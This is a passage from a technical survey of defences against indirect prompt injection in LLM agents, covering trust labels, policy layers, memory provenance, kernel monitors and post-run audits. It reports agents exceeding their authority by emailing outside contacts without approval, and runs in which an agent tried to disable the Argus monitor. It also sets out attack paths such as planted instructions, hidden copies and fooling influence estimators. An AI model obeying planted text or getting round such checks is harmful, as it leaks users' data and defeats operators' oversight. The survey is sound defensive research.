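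*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) proves that once a call fails a check on trust or on permitted readers, reading more data cannot make it pass, because each join leaves the context label the same or makes it more restrictive. In one of the paper's examples, about confidentiality, an agent fetches a customer's support ticket that only staff may read. From then on, it cannot file a public bug report on GitHub, even one that contains nothing from the ticket.

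Hidden variables avoid the problem if the planning model can work without reading the data. If it has to read the data, the designer must either keep the label from spreading or let someone remove it.

### Passing on only the labels that mattered

The calendar page had no effect on the three emails, so the program could safely ignore the page's label if it could detect this. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) proposes estimating which inputs influenced the model's output and passing on only their labels.

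RTBAS, a defence by Zhong and colleagues (2025), uses the same idea. According to Kolluri and colleagues, it has two kinds of estimator: one uses attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes), and the other uses a language model as a judge. If the estimate is correct, all three emails in the example would go out, but an email that repeated advice from the web page would still count as untrusted.

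Security then depends on the estimator, because a wrong estimate can drop a label and cause the program to allow a call that it should have blocked. The cautious rule never drops a label, though it can block too much.

Such mistakes are hard to avoid because text can influence an action without appearing in it. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026), a poisoned search result claims that a new compliance procedure requires agents to submit their results to a certain server. The agent sends its research there. The outgoing data contains nothing from the poisoned result, so a program that compared the two texts would find no connection. Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that looks for this kind of influence after a run has finished. It missed three of 40 such cases in their tests.

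An attacker can also target the estimator. A model that judges influence has to read the untrusted text, and that text might cause it to give a low score. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a possible consequence in its own system, which protects an agent's long-term memory. The system can score each source's influence on a new note from 0 to 1 and ignore sources at or below a threshold. If it ignores every source, the note counts as fully trusted. An operator can reverse this default, but doing so causes more false alarms.

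Long chains of summaries cause trouble even if nobody attacks the estimator. Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests include a chain in which each note summarises the one before, and the influence score at step $k$ is

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{\,k-1}.$$

With a threshold of 0.3, the fourth note inherits the untrusted label because it scores 0.31. The fifth scores 0.22, so it becomes trusted, although the attacker's suggestion may have survived every rewording. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the label on the fifth note but also apply it to more notes that the attacker had barely influenced.

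### Reading in a disposable branch

APPA, the system that Kravchenko and colleagues built, keeps the cautious rule and moves the reading elsewhere. In one of their examples, a support agent has to read an issue on a public website and then update an internal database. Reading the page in the main conversation would block the update, so the agent reads it in a temporary branch:

1. The agent specifies the form of the answer it needs: a ticket number, a severity and a component, with the last two chosen from fixed lists.
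2. The program copies the conversation so far, along with its label, into a new branch.
3. The branch reads the page and becomes untrusted. It can call other tools, but the program applies the rules for an untrusted context.
4. The branch submits its answer. The program checks that the answer has the right form, passes it to the main conversation and discards the rest of the branch.

The branch starts with a copy of the main conversation's text, so it has to start with the main conversation's label too. Otherwise, an agent that had read a private file could open a branch with a public label and send the file from there.

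FIDES can get a similar answer of a fixed type from its reading model, but APPA's branch is a complete agent, so it can also follow a link or open another document before it answers. The developer does not have to divide the whole system between two models in advance, because an ordinary agent opens a branch only when it needs one.

As with FIDES, an attacker who controls the page can still pick a false answer, so APPA treats the answer as untrusted unless the operator has decided to trust answers of that form for that purpose. APPA also keeps the answer's confidentiality restrictions. Discarding the branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

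When APPA refuses a call, it gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent might have to complete a missing step, such as logging a legal check, or run the data through an approved program that removes personal details. It can also request approval from an authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The approval covers only that call with those exact arguments and leaves the context label unchanged, so it does not loosen the restrictions on later calls.

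Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA in 6,600 runs, of which 1,320 used its full protection and the rest were comparisons. They used three models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In half of the runs, they added a prompt that encouraged the model to follow instructions embedded in data. No attack succeeded in the runs with full protection.

The evaluation leaves out AgentDojo for two reasons. GPT-5.6 Luna did not follow the benchmark's planted instructions in any of 160 workspace-suite runs without a defence, so zero successful attacks with a defence would be little evidence that the defence works. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end soon after the agent reads something, which leaves no later action for label creep to block. Utility figures from AgentDojo may therefore understate the problem for an agent that works through a long list of jobs.

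APPA's own benchmark, Bench-Corp, tests longer work. In one of its 20 tasks, the agent has to review a post on a public forum, file an internal note and send a routine update to the whole company. APPA completed between 87% and 91% of runs, depending on the model and prompt. A matching agent without APPA's restrictions completed between 88% and 93%, but attacks succeeded against it in 30% to 38% of runs.

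Branching accounts for much of APPA's utility. With GPT-5.6 Luna, utility was 88.0% for the full system, 56.5% without branches, and 35.0% with branches but without the suggested ways to continue after a refusal. All three versions stopped every attack, so measuring only attack success would have shown no difference between them.

On AgentThreatBench, a public set of 24 tasks, APPA's utility was 64% to 77%, compared with 83% to 98% for an unprotected agent. Some of this gap comes from three tasks in which APPA usually failed because its correct answer did not contain the exact phrase the scorer required.

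These results are encouraging, but Kravchenko and colleagues designed Bench-Corp together with APPA, and each set of runs repeats the same few tasks. Their comparison is also weak evidence against FIDES, because the policies in the two FIDES versions they configured had no rules for several things the tasks tested, including exact recipients and required approvals. Those versions completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs and let 26% to 35% of attacks through.

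### Asking the user at the right moment

An answer from a fixed list doesn't help much when the user tells the agent to complete a to-do list in an email, because the planning model has to read the to-do items and may need to act on each one. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, partly for tasks like this. It can ask the user to endorse the email before the planning model reads it.

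If the list in the email has ten items and each requires a restricted action, an agent that reads it without endorsement has to ask for approval ten times. Prudentia can instead ask the user once to endorse the email. If the user does, the program relabels the email as trusted, and the agent can complete all ten items without asking again.

Prudentia is also designed to avoid unnecessary questions. FIDES's planning model is not given the rules, so it may open a hidden variable even if this will block its next call. Prudentia includes the rules in the tool descriptions and lets the planning model track its own context label. Before opening a variable, the model is supposed to use a planning tool to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

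In one test, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. Prudentia planned no restricted actions after reading the data, so it opened the data without asking for endorsement. This made the context untrusted, but that did not matter because the agent only had to show the user the answer.

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how independently an agent can work. Let $v_i$ be the number of times the agent needs a person's permission in task $i$, and let $n$ be the number of tasks. The human-in-the-loop load, or HITL load, is the total number of such requests in completed tasks:

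$$\text{HITL load} = \sum_{i\ \text{completed}} v_i.$$

The other measure is the task completion rate with at most $k$ requests per task:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{number of completed tasks with } v_i \le k}{n}.$$

TCR@0 counts only tasks that the agent finishes alone, while TCR@∞ allows any number of requests for approval. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies unfairly compared a protected agent's TCR@0 with an unprotected agent's TCR@∞. Many products ask for approval before every consequential action. An ordinary GPT-5 agent that did this completed 72.3% of AgentDojo's tasks in total but only 35.1% without asking. The argument is convincing for products that require approval, but an operator whose agent already runs unattended would still lose some utility by adding the rules.

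The table compares FIDES and Prudentia on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. The figures are averages over five repetitions.

| Model | FIDES, TCR@0 | Prudentia, TCR@0 | FIDES, HITL load | Prudentia, HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

With GPT-5, Prudentia needed permission about once for every 11 tasks it completed, while FIDES needed it about once for every two. With GPT-4o, Prudentia did worse than FIDES on both measures, so the design seems to need a model that can plan around the rules. The planning also makes Prudentia more expensive. With GPT-4o, it averaged 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the suite, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES.

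Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for browser agents with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Planted instructions diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. Prudentia prevented all the attacks without needing any approvals. With every model, it also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, probably because the planning model never read the planted instructions.

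WASP is a favourable test for this design. The user only asks the agent to comment on a post or vote for it, so the planning model can leave the text of every post hidden. The results therefore support hiding untrusted text wherever possible, but WASP does not test endorsement.

Endorsement relies on the user to notice an attack. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, perhaps in invisible characters, a user who endorses the email containing the list lets the agent carry out that item too. Ten separate approvals would be more tiresome, but the user could notice a strange recipient when the agent tried to send an email. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve legitimate actions and stop malicious ones. They did not test whether people do this and left the design of the request screen to future work.

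Prudentia offers no similar blanket decision for confidentiality. Whether a disclosure is acceptable often depends on the situation, so Kolluri and colleagues prefer to ask for approval of each one. This suits an agent whose job is to send information out, but sharing private data with ten new readers could still take ten approvals.

### Taint that outlasts the session

Starting a new conversation is a simple way to fix label creep, since the new context is trusted again. This is safe only if the agent carries nothing untrusted into the new conversation. Many agents save notes or documents for later use, and if an agent doesn't save the labels with them, it could later treat an attacker's text as trusted data.

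*SPA* gives the example of an agent that reads an invoice on Monday and saves the details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account and a planted instruction. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the planning model reads the saved invoice, it may follow the instruction. Even if it passes the account number to the payment tool without reading the invoice, the money can still go to the attacker.

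SPA stores each result in three parts: the value, its security label, and a description of what the value represents. The planning model writes a complete plan for each request, as in CaMeL, but can read only the descriptions of saved results. A description might show that an invoice from Monday is available without revealing the account number. When a later plan uses the invoice, the program restores its original label, so the account number is still untrusted. A strict payment rule will then block the payment, even if the invoice is genuine.

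To measure this effect, SPA's developers split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into a conversation of two to five requests. With label checks on, the agent retrieved the right result in 89.9% of cases where the earlier step had saved it. But the checks reduced utility from 62.5% to 35.3%, mostly by rejecting plans that passed untrusted data to tools requiring trusted data.

The test provides much less evidence about security. Attacks succeeded in only 0.3% of runs without the checks, 0.2% with them, and 0.6% even when the planning model could read the saved values. *SPA* acknowledges that AgentDojo's attack is a weak test of instructions that take effect in a later conversation. The case for keeping labels in memory therefore rests on the attack path in the invoice example rather than on these figures.

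An agent's own notes are harder to handle than a saved invoice. If the agent reads a supplier's document and saves only its own summary, a digital signature could prove that the agent wrote the summary and that nobody has changed it since. But the signature would still be valid if the supplier had planted the idea that the agent summarised.

MemLineage, Ouyang and Hou's system, signs each note the agent writes and records which earlier entries the agent had retrieved when it wrote the note. The system can follow these links back to an outside document. The agent may still use the note to answer a question, but the system checks where the note came from before the agent can use it as grounds for a sensitive call, such as sending an email.

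Ouyang and Hou tested this with a supplier's document that the agent summarised in one session and recalled in the next. In a scripted version, the summary triggered an email when there was no defence and when there were only signatures, but MemLineage blocked it. This test used the cautious setting, which counts everything the agent retrieved as an influence.

In the same test with real models and no defence, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the email in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, no email went out. The samples are small, and for GPT-5.3-Codex the true rate of emails sent with MemLineage could be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level. The scripted result is better evidence that the links work as intended, while the trials with real models show that the attack is plausible.

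MemLineage can also rescue a blocked task. If planted text has changed the recipient of a payment, the program can substitute the recipient from a trusted bill and try again. In six banking tests, this let the agent complete five tasks, compared with four when the program simply refused the call. The substitution works only if a trusted source contains the right value. An email agent could restore a manager's address from the company directory, but not the address of a new customer who is not in any record.

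### Finding a leak after the run

NeuroTaint searches the log of a finished run for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive calls, such as sending an email. Unlike a simple content scanner, it can find data that the model has reworded. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a planted instruction makes an agent include a polished rewrite of a confidential patient note in a research memo.

The tool starts with checks for copied content that need little computation. It can add a random marker to text from a source and look for the marker in the outgoing call. It also looks for sequences of characters that the source and the call share. To find reworded content, it converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how similar the lists are. It also compares small sections of the source this way, since one planted sentence may have little effect on the overall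 meaning of a long web page.

If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint tests whether the untrusted text influenced the agent's decision. It replaces that text in the log with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the answer is no, the tool reports a connection. It also saves source labels with the agent's memories, so it can connect a document from Monday to a report written on Thursday.

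Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios covering 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive call. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Ten of the 13 misses involved reworded content, often paraphrased several times or held in memory before being used.

Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES found 108 flows, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. The false alarms arose mostly because FIDES is meant to treat any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive call as a risk, whether or not the content got through. The missed flows are more surprising for such a cautious method. Forty of them came from four frameworks where this version flagged nothing, which may reflect how it was connected to those frameworks. It also lost its labels between sessions. The comparison shows that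 NeuroTaint is better at explaining a finished run, but not that it would be better at preventing a leak.

A program could run the same checks before each call, but their errors would then directly affect the agent's calls. At TaintBench's rates, the checks would miss 6.5% of real flows and wrongly flag 8% of harmless cases. An attacker could also keep rewording a planted instruction until its similarity score fell below the threshold, but rewording would not help against FIDES's rule.

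False alarms are less of a problem in an audit because someone can review them later. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also eight real flows. The audit itself took an average of 0.25 seconds per step and did not delay the agent, because it ran after the agent had finished.

By then, though, the email has also been sent. If the audit finds a password in it, the operator can change the password, perhaps before the attacker uses it. If the audit finds a patient's diagnosis, the operator can tell the patient and fix the rule that let it out, but cannot make the diagnosis private again.

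## Can rules on tool calls tell wanted messages from unwanted ones?

A policy layer is a reference monitor that checks only the tool calls a model requests. Its rules cover the tool's name and arguments, such as an email's recipient. The model can read everything, including the attacker's text. A policy layer can stop an email before it goes out, which an audit can't, and it doesn't need the labels that information-flow control requires.

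### Rules on names and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy layer of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a particular tool when the arguments meet certain conditions, and specifies what happens after a refusal. A condition can compare values, look for a value in a list, check the length of a list or match text against a pattern.

When the agent requests a tool call, the program checks that tool's "forbid" rules first and refuses the call if one matches. Otherwise, it checks the "allow" rules and refuses the call unless one matches. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

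After a refusal, the program can end the run, ask the user what to do or return an error message to the agent. Shi and colleagues use the error message by default, and include the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task. An attack may then cause one failed call, but the agent still completes the user's task.

Here is a short policy for the Project X request, in a simplified version of Progent's notation:

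```
allow search_emails when query == "Project X"
allow send_email    when to == ["manager@example.com"]
                     and cc.length == 0 and bcc.length == 0
```

The last line is easy to forget. Without it, the agent could write to the manager and send the attacker a hidden copy.

Suppose the model has read a planted instruction and may obey it. The policy gives these answers to three emails it might try to send:

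| Email | Recipient | Body | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted email | Manager | Summary of the Project X emails | Allow |
| Email to the attacker | Attacker | Top email in the mailbox | Refuse |
| Wanted email with stolen text | Manager | The summary, followed by a colleague's salary | Allow |

The email with the salary passes because no condition applies to the body. Whoever writes the policy can't specify the right body in advance, since the summary doesn't exist until the agent has read the emails. A pattern could block text that looks like a card number, but it would have the same weaknesses as a content scanner. The gap is more serious if the permitted recipient is the attacker, like the supplier who hides a request for the project's budget.

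*Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes a general limit of enforcement without context, which can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved destination but not from sending too much information to an approved one. The paper proposes checking each transfer against the sender, the recipient, the task and the labels on the data, which amounts to information-flow control.

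### How a model writes and updates the policy

Whoever writes the Project X policy must know the manager's address, but the user wrote only "my manager". Somebody would have to look up the address and write a new policy for every request. Progent gives this work to a language model, which reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, lists the tools the task needs and restricts their arguments.

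The first policy may be too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out the actions in an email with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy only allows the agent to search for that email. The email contains a request for a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes a policy that also allows reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting a message. Once the agent has found the name, the model restricts the posts to that name. The agent then reads the recent mail, which includes an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the model follows that instruction, it will propose adding the email tool to the policy.

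The model makes each update in two steps. It first decides whether an update might be necessary, based on the request and the tool call but not the call's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy. An attacker can influence this proposal, so the program compares it with the current policy before applying it. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. The program applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

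$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one refused. To check this, an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ refuses. If it finds one, the update is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing the manager's address with the attacker's is an expansion too, although the policy still allows only one recipient.

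Without approval, the agent's permissions can only shrink. This guarantee is useful, but only as strong as the broadest policy someone has approved. In the Slack example, the approved policy allowed posts to anyone until the agent had looked up the name. If an attacker controlled the result of that lookup, the model could restrict posts to the attacker's account, and the program would accept this as a reduction. An email agent has the same problem if it takes the new project lead's address from a message.

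### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little or no loss of utility. On Agent Security Bench, another set of simulated attacks, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. No attack succeeded when the rules were written by hand.

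The 1.0% rate shows how well the model wrote policies even when it had read the attacker's text. It does not measure the guarantee about shrinking permissions, because the program approved every expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which lowered the rate to 2.5% without any updates. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. That result depends on a careful reviewer, since Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would reject malicious addresses and unrestricted payments.

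Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the approval burden was small. But the request already determines most of the steps in AgentDojo's tasks. An agent that works through other people's to-do lists would probably need approval more often.

Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy updates, such as adding "Don't forget to update the policy accordingly" to a planted instruction. These attacks raised the success rate only slightly. *Trident* still treats the updates as a weakness because planted text can widen the policy, so it requires even approved calls to pass a fixed root policy.

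On AgentDojo, the policies also allowed all the read-only tools that Shi and colleagues considered non-sensitive. An operator who copies this setting should exclude page requests, because they are outgoing calls.

### Who should write the rules?

An administrator can write fixed rules once, and no email can change them. Progent also supports these and checks them first, so a policy written by a model can't allow a call that the company has forbidden. Fixed rules work well for absolute bans, such as never attaching a file from the payroll folder, but much worse for deciding whether today's request justifies an email to a particular person.

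In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) compared fixed rules with Conseca, their system for generating a policy for each request. As in Progent, a model writes the rules and ordinary code enforces them. But Conseca's model receives only information that the developer trusts, such as the request, the tool descriptions and a list of known email addresses. It never receives the results of the agent's tool calls, so a planted email can't influence the policy.

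The test used 20 file and email tasks and an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. The figures are averages over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Refused inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, blocks every change | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

For the last column, Tsai and Bagdasarian added an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The agent without a policy forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorise mail. Conseca blocked this in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails", where the user had arguably authorised it. This small test used only one planted email, but it shows why the rules should depend on the user's request.

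Conseca adds a written reason to each rule so that a person can check it. In one of the paper's examples, a user named Alice wants urgent work emails answered. The stated reason is that the recipient must be on the list of work addresses, but the rule accepts any text containing "@work.com". It would accept an address Alice has never used, and even bob@work.com.example.net, which belongs to whoever controls example.net. Someone who read only the reason would miss both errors, so an operator should also test the rules on addresses they should refuse.

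Conseca's main limitation is that the model writes the policy from trusted information alone, which is also what protects it. If the user writes "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model writes the policy without knowing what the tasks are. Progent can adapt its policy after the agent has read the email, but an attacker may then influence the proposed rules. For Project X, Conseca's approach is better as long as the trusted information includes the manager's address. An agent that has to act on the contents of an inbox needs policy updates, and someone other than the model should approve any that expand the agent's permissions.

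### Harmful sequences of permitted calls

Progent and Conseca check each call separately, so they can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of an agent that floods inboxes with individually harmless emails. An attacker can also steal data through a combination of permitted calls. Suppose the user wants the average salary from the payroll file and a delivery date from a supplier. The policy must let the agent open the file and email the supplier. If planted text makes the agent put the salaries in that email, the policy still allows both calls.

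A rule could instead forbid sending email after opening the payroll file. To enforce it, the program needs either a record of earlier calls or a complete plan. CaMeLoT, the extension of CaMeL, checks such rules against CaMeL's plan.

Nikolaou and colleagues write these rules in temporal logic, which can express ideas such as "always" and "until". In their notation, the payroll rule would be

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{open payroll file} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AG}\,\neg\,\text{send email}).$$

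**A** means "on every path through the plan" and **G** means "at every step from here on". The rule therefore forbids sending any email after the plan opens the payroll file. This is broad enough to block even an email to the payroll office.

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the check with a plan that reads a Slack channel, asks the reading model to find Bob's address in the messages, and sends a message to that address. One of the rules requires a trusted recipient:

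1. CaMeLoT turns the plan into a graph with a state for the start, each of the three calls and the end.
2. It marks the address as untrusted because the reading model took it from the channel's messages.
3. A model checker, a program that explores every path through such a graph, finds that the last call would use an untrusted recipient.
4. CaMeLoT describes this path to the planning model and asks for a new plan.

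The planning model might solve the problem by taking Bob's address from a trusted directory, but no new plan will help if the channel is the only source of the address.

The checker treats both branches of a condition as possible because it does not work out which one the program will take. This keeps it from missing a violation, but can also make it reject a plan because of a path the program would never follow. CaMeLoT also treats data as untrusted if nobody can know its origin before the run.

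Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL and CaMeLoT on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and almost no plan repair. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and 42 of those succeeded under both systems. Both systems blocked another 17. Adding the earlier check can therefore reduce the number of tasks completed, although repairing the rejected plans might recover some of them.

A rule can require the plan to request approval before a drastic step, but CaMeLoT's check runs before anyone has answered the request, so the approval tool itself has to stop the run if the answer is no.

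### Programs that the agent starts

An agent that chooses one step at a time has no complete plan to check. If it can run shell commands, its tool calls also don't show everything it does. For example, the agent might request a command that runs a script that connects to an attacker's server. Progent would never check that connection because it is not a tool call.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) moves the check into the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program needs to open a file or a network connection. The paper's system, Argus, uses eBPF, a Linux feature for attaching small programs to kernel events. Argus tracks the agent's process and every program that process starts, directly or indirectly.

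Argus first captures the user's request, accepting only text entered through a trusted input such as the keyboard. A language model reads only this text and lists the files and hosts named in it. Ordinary code then discards any item that does not appear word for word in the request. The administrator can add hosts that many tasks need, such as a site for downloading software packages.

When a tracked program tries to connect to a host that is not on either list, the kernel pauses it. A second language model receives a record of the attempt and decides whether it fits the user's request. Argus allows the connection only if this model approves it with a confidence of at least 0.7.

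Argus also handles a simple sequence of harmful steps. If a program reads a sensitive file, such as a store of passwords, Argus marks the program as tainted, along with any programs it starts and files it writes. A tainted program may connect freely only to hosts named in the request. Even if the administrator has approved a host, the second model must also approve the connection, because an attacker might have an account there. The agent itself becomes tainted when it receives the program's output and stays tainted for the rest of the session, which is another form of label creep.

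In one of the paper's examples, the user asks the agent to fix a failing test, and a project file contains an instruction to upload the user's Amazon cloud credentials. One program reads the credentials and passes them to a second, which tries to contact the attacker's server. Argus ends only the second program. The agent learns that the command failed and can continue with the test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session.

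Kashyap and colleagues built ORBIT, a benchmark of 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones in which agents run real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. They judged success by evidence such as a particular file or network event, without relying on Argus's alerts.

| Model | Attack success without Argus | Attack success with Argus | Utility without Argus | Utility with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm |
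|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 96.8% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 98.4% | 97.6% | 27.9% |

The 38.9% attack success rate for GPT-5.1 includes 15 failed attempts to disable Argus, which the other rates exclude. Without them, it would be 44.1%.

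Argus preserves utility well, but its protection is uneven. With GPT-5.1, it stopped all attacks in the command-execution group, but 80% of the attacks that used search results to steal data still succeeded. Kashyap and colleagues explain that searches and page requests look much the same at the kernel level whether the user or the attacker wanted them, so the decision often falls to the second language model. A browsing agent makes such requests constantly. With GLM-5.2, Argus's false alarms also included every harmless run in the web-page group.

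In the same test with GPT-5.1, CaMeL stopped 54.8% of attacks and had a utility of 77.0%, so Argus did better on both measures. CaMeL did far better against AgentDojo's attacks, which don't involve a real shell. This comparison of Argus and CaMeL is therefore more useful for choosing a defence for a coding agent than for an email agent.

A kernel check on network destinations usually can't tell an email to the manager from one to the attacker, because an agent usually sends all its mail through one server. A rule on the email tool can tell them apart, but it can't stop a script that makes its own connection. An agent that can both send email and run programs needs both checks.

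## Can an agent act on an email without its author taking control?

A rule on tool calls works best when it is clear from the user's request which calls the agent needs. This isn't clear from a request such as "take care of what the caterer asks for in the email", because the steps are in the email. The agent has to use the email's contents to do the job, but if it follows them freely, it will obey anyone who managed to put a line in the email.

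### How much the user leaves to the email

*Trident* distinguishes three degrees of data dependence, according to how much of the plan a request leaves to outside content.

In a request with no dependence, the user names every action, as in "email Jane that I'll be 15 minutes late". The Project X request also has no dependence, because the emails affect the wording of the summary but not the steps the agent takes.

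A request with partial dependence fixes some things and leaves others open. In the caterer example, the user tells the agent to take care of the email that Jane forwarded about last week's team event, pay from the team account and let her know when everything is done. The agent knows who forwarded the email, what it concerns and which account to use, but it has to read the email to find out whom to pay and what else to do.

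A request with full dependence specifies only where to look, as in "do what Jane's email says".

Stating limits in the request helps even when nobody is attacking the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this with 100 email threads in which a colleague asked the agent to do something within its authority, such as creating a ticket, and also to email an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside email in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

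### Why no policy can settle "do what this email says"

Suppose the forwarded email ends with a request to send the attendee list to an outside address, and the user has told the agent to do what the email says. The caterer may need the list to check for allergies, or an attacker may have added the line. The email's wording is the same in both cases, and the user's request covers both.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved that if the agent has no other evidence, its chance of carrying out the attack and its chance of blocking the genuine request add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

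A better model would not solve this, because the email does not contain the missing information. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo et al., 2026) gives the simpler example of a request to summarise all "urgent" emails. Even a perfect model can't determine whether the user means emails with a deadline in the next 24 hours or those with a particular label. The agent has to ask the user or learn the answer from their earlier conversations.

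Partial dependence is more promising, but a fixed rule can still block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. Xiang and colleagues show this with a payment rule from CaMeL's AgentDojo tests, which requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user writes "please pay the bill from xyz@abc.com", the rule blocks the payment because the account number comes from the bill. If the user writes "pay Joe back for the bouquet of flowers he bought", the rule accepts the recipient but does not check the amount. If the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page could inflate the payment.

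The rules therefore have to adapt to the task and to what the agent finds. Progent's policy updates do this, but planted text can influence them. The system in *Trident* prepares the rules before the agent reads anything untrusted and leaves blanks for details such as the payee.

### Trident's three models

Trident divides the agent's work among three models. A reference monitor checks everything they produce.

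| Model | What it receives | What it produces | What Trident withholds from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning model | The user's request, tool descriptions, names of hidden variables and short answers from fixed sets | Tool calls and questions about the hidden data | The text of untrusted data |
| Reading model | The user's request, one question and the untrusted text it concerns | An answer in a set form | Tools, and any memory of earlier questions |
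| Policy-writing model | The user's request, tool descriptions and the administrator's policy | Rules for this task | Tool results, the planning model's requests and the reading model's answers |

The first two models resemble those in CaMeL and FIDES. The third has to work without the planning model's requests because they may depend on the email's contents. If those requests could lead to new rules, an attacker could influence the rules indirectly through the planning model.

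If outsiders can't write to a source, such as an internal directory, the administrator can declare it trusted, and the planning model can then read its data directly.

### Three layers of policy

The administrator writes the root policy before deployment. It applies to every task, and neither the agent nor the user can change it. In the caterer example, the root policy lets the agent email colleagues and vendors' contacts on file, pay up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file, manage the user's calendar and share files inside the company. This policy would be too loose on its own, since a planted instruction could make the agent send a second payment or share the attendee list with the whole company.

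When a task starts, the policy-writing model narrows the root policy to what this task might need. This narrowed policy is the task ceiling, which here allows one payment and replies to Jane and to one vendor contact. The task policy is narrower and covers only what the agent may do at a given moment. At first, the agent may read Jane's email and reply to her, but may not pay anyone.

Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the monitor verifies that each policy fits inside the next. With $A(P)$ again standing for the calls that policy $P$ allows, it checks that

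$$A(P_{\text{task}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{ceiling}}) \subseteq A(P_{\text{root}}).$$

It makes the same comparison for sequences of calls, because several payments can each stay under a cap but together exceed it. If a check fails, the policy-writing model receives a counterexample and can try again a limited number of times.

### Templates and the caterer's invoice

The task policy eventually has to allow a payment, but only the email identifies the caterer. Trident handles this with policy templates, which are rules with a blank to fill in. One template permits a single payment of at most $5,000 to an account from a vendor record on file. Another permits a single email to the contact on the same record.

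The administrator writes the templates as part of the root policy. The policy-writing model selects the ones a task may use and can make them stricter, for instance by lowering the cap to $2,500 if the user mentioned that limit. It can't write a new template or loosen an existing one. During the run, the monitor fills in the blank without calling any model.

The caterer task then runs like this:

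1. The agent fetches Jane's email, and the monitor stores the text in a hidden variable.
2. The planning model sends the reading model a form. It asks whether the email contains an invoice, which of the three vendors sent it, what the amount is and how to reply. The planning model receives the first two answers because they come from fixed sets. The amount and the drafted reply stay hidden.
3. The planning model looks up that vendor in the company's records. The monitor fills in both templates from the record, so the task policy now allows one payment to the caterer's account and one email to its contact.
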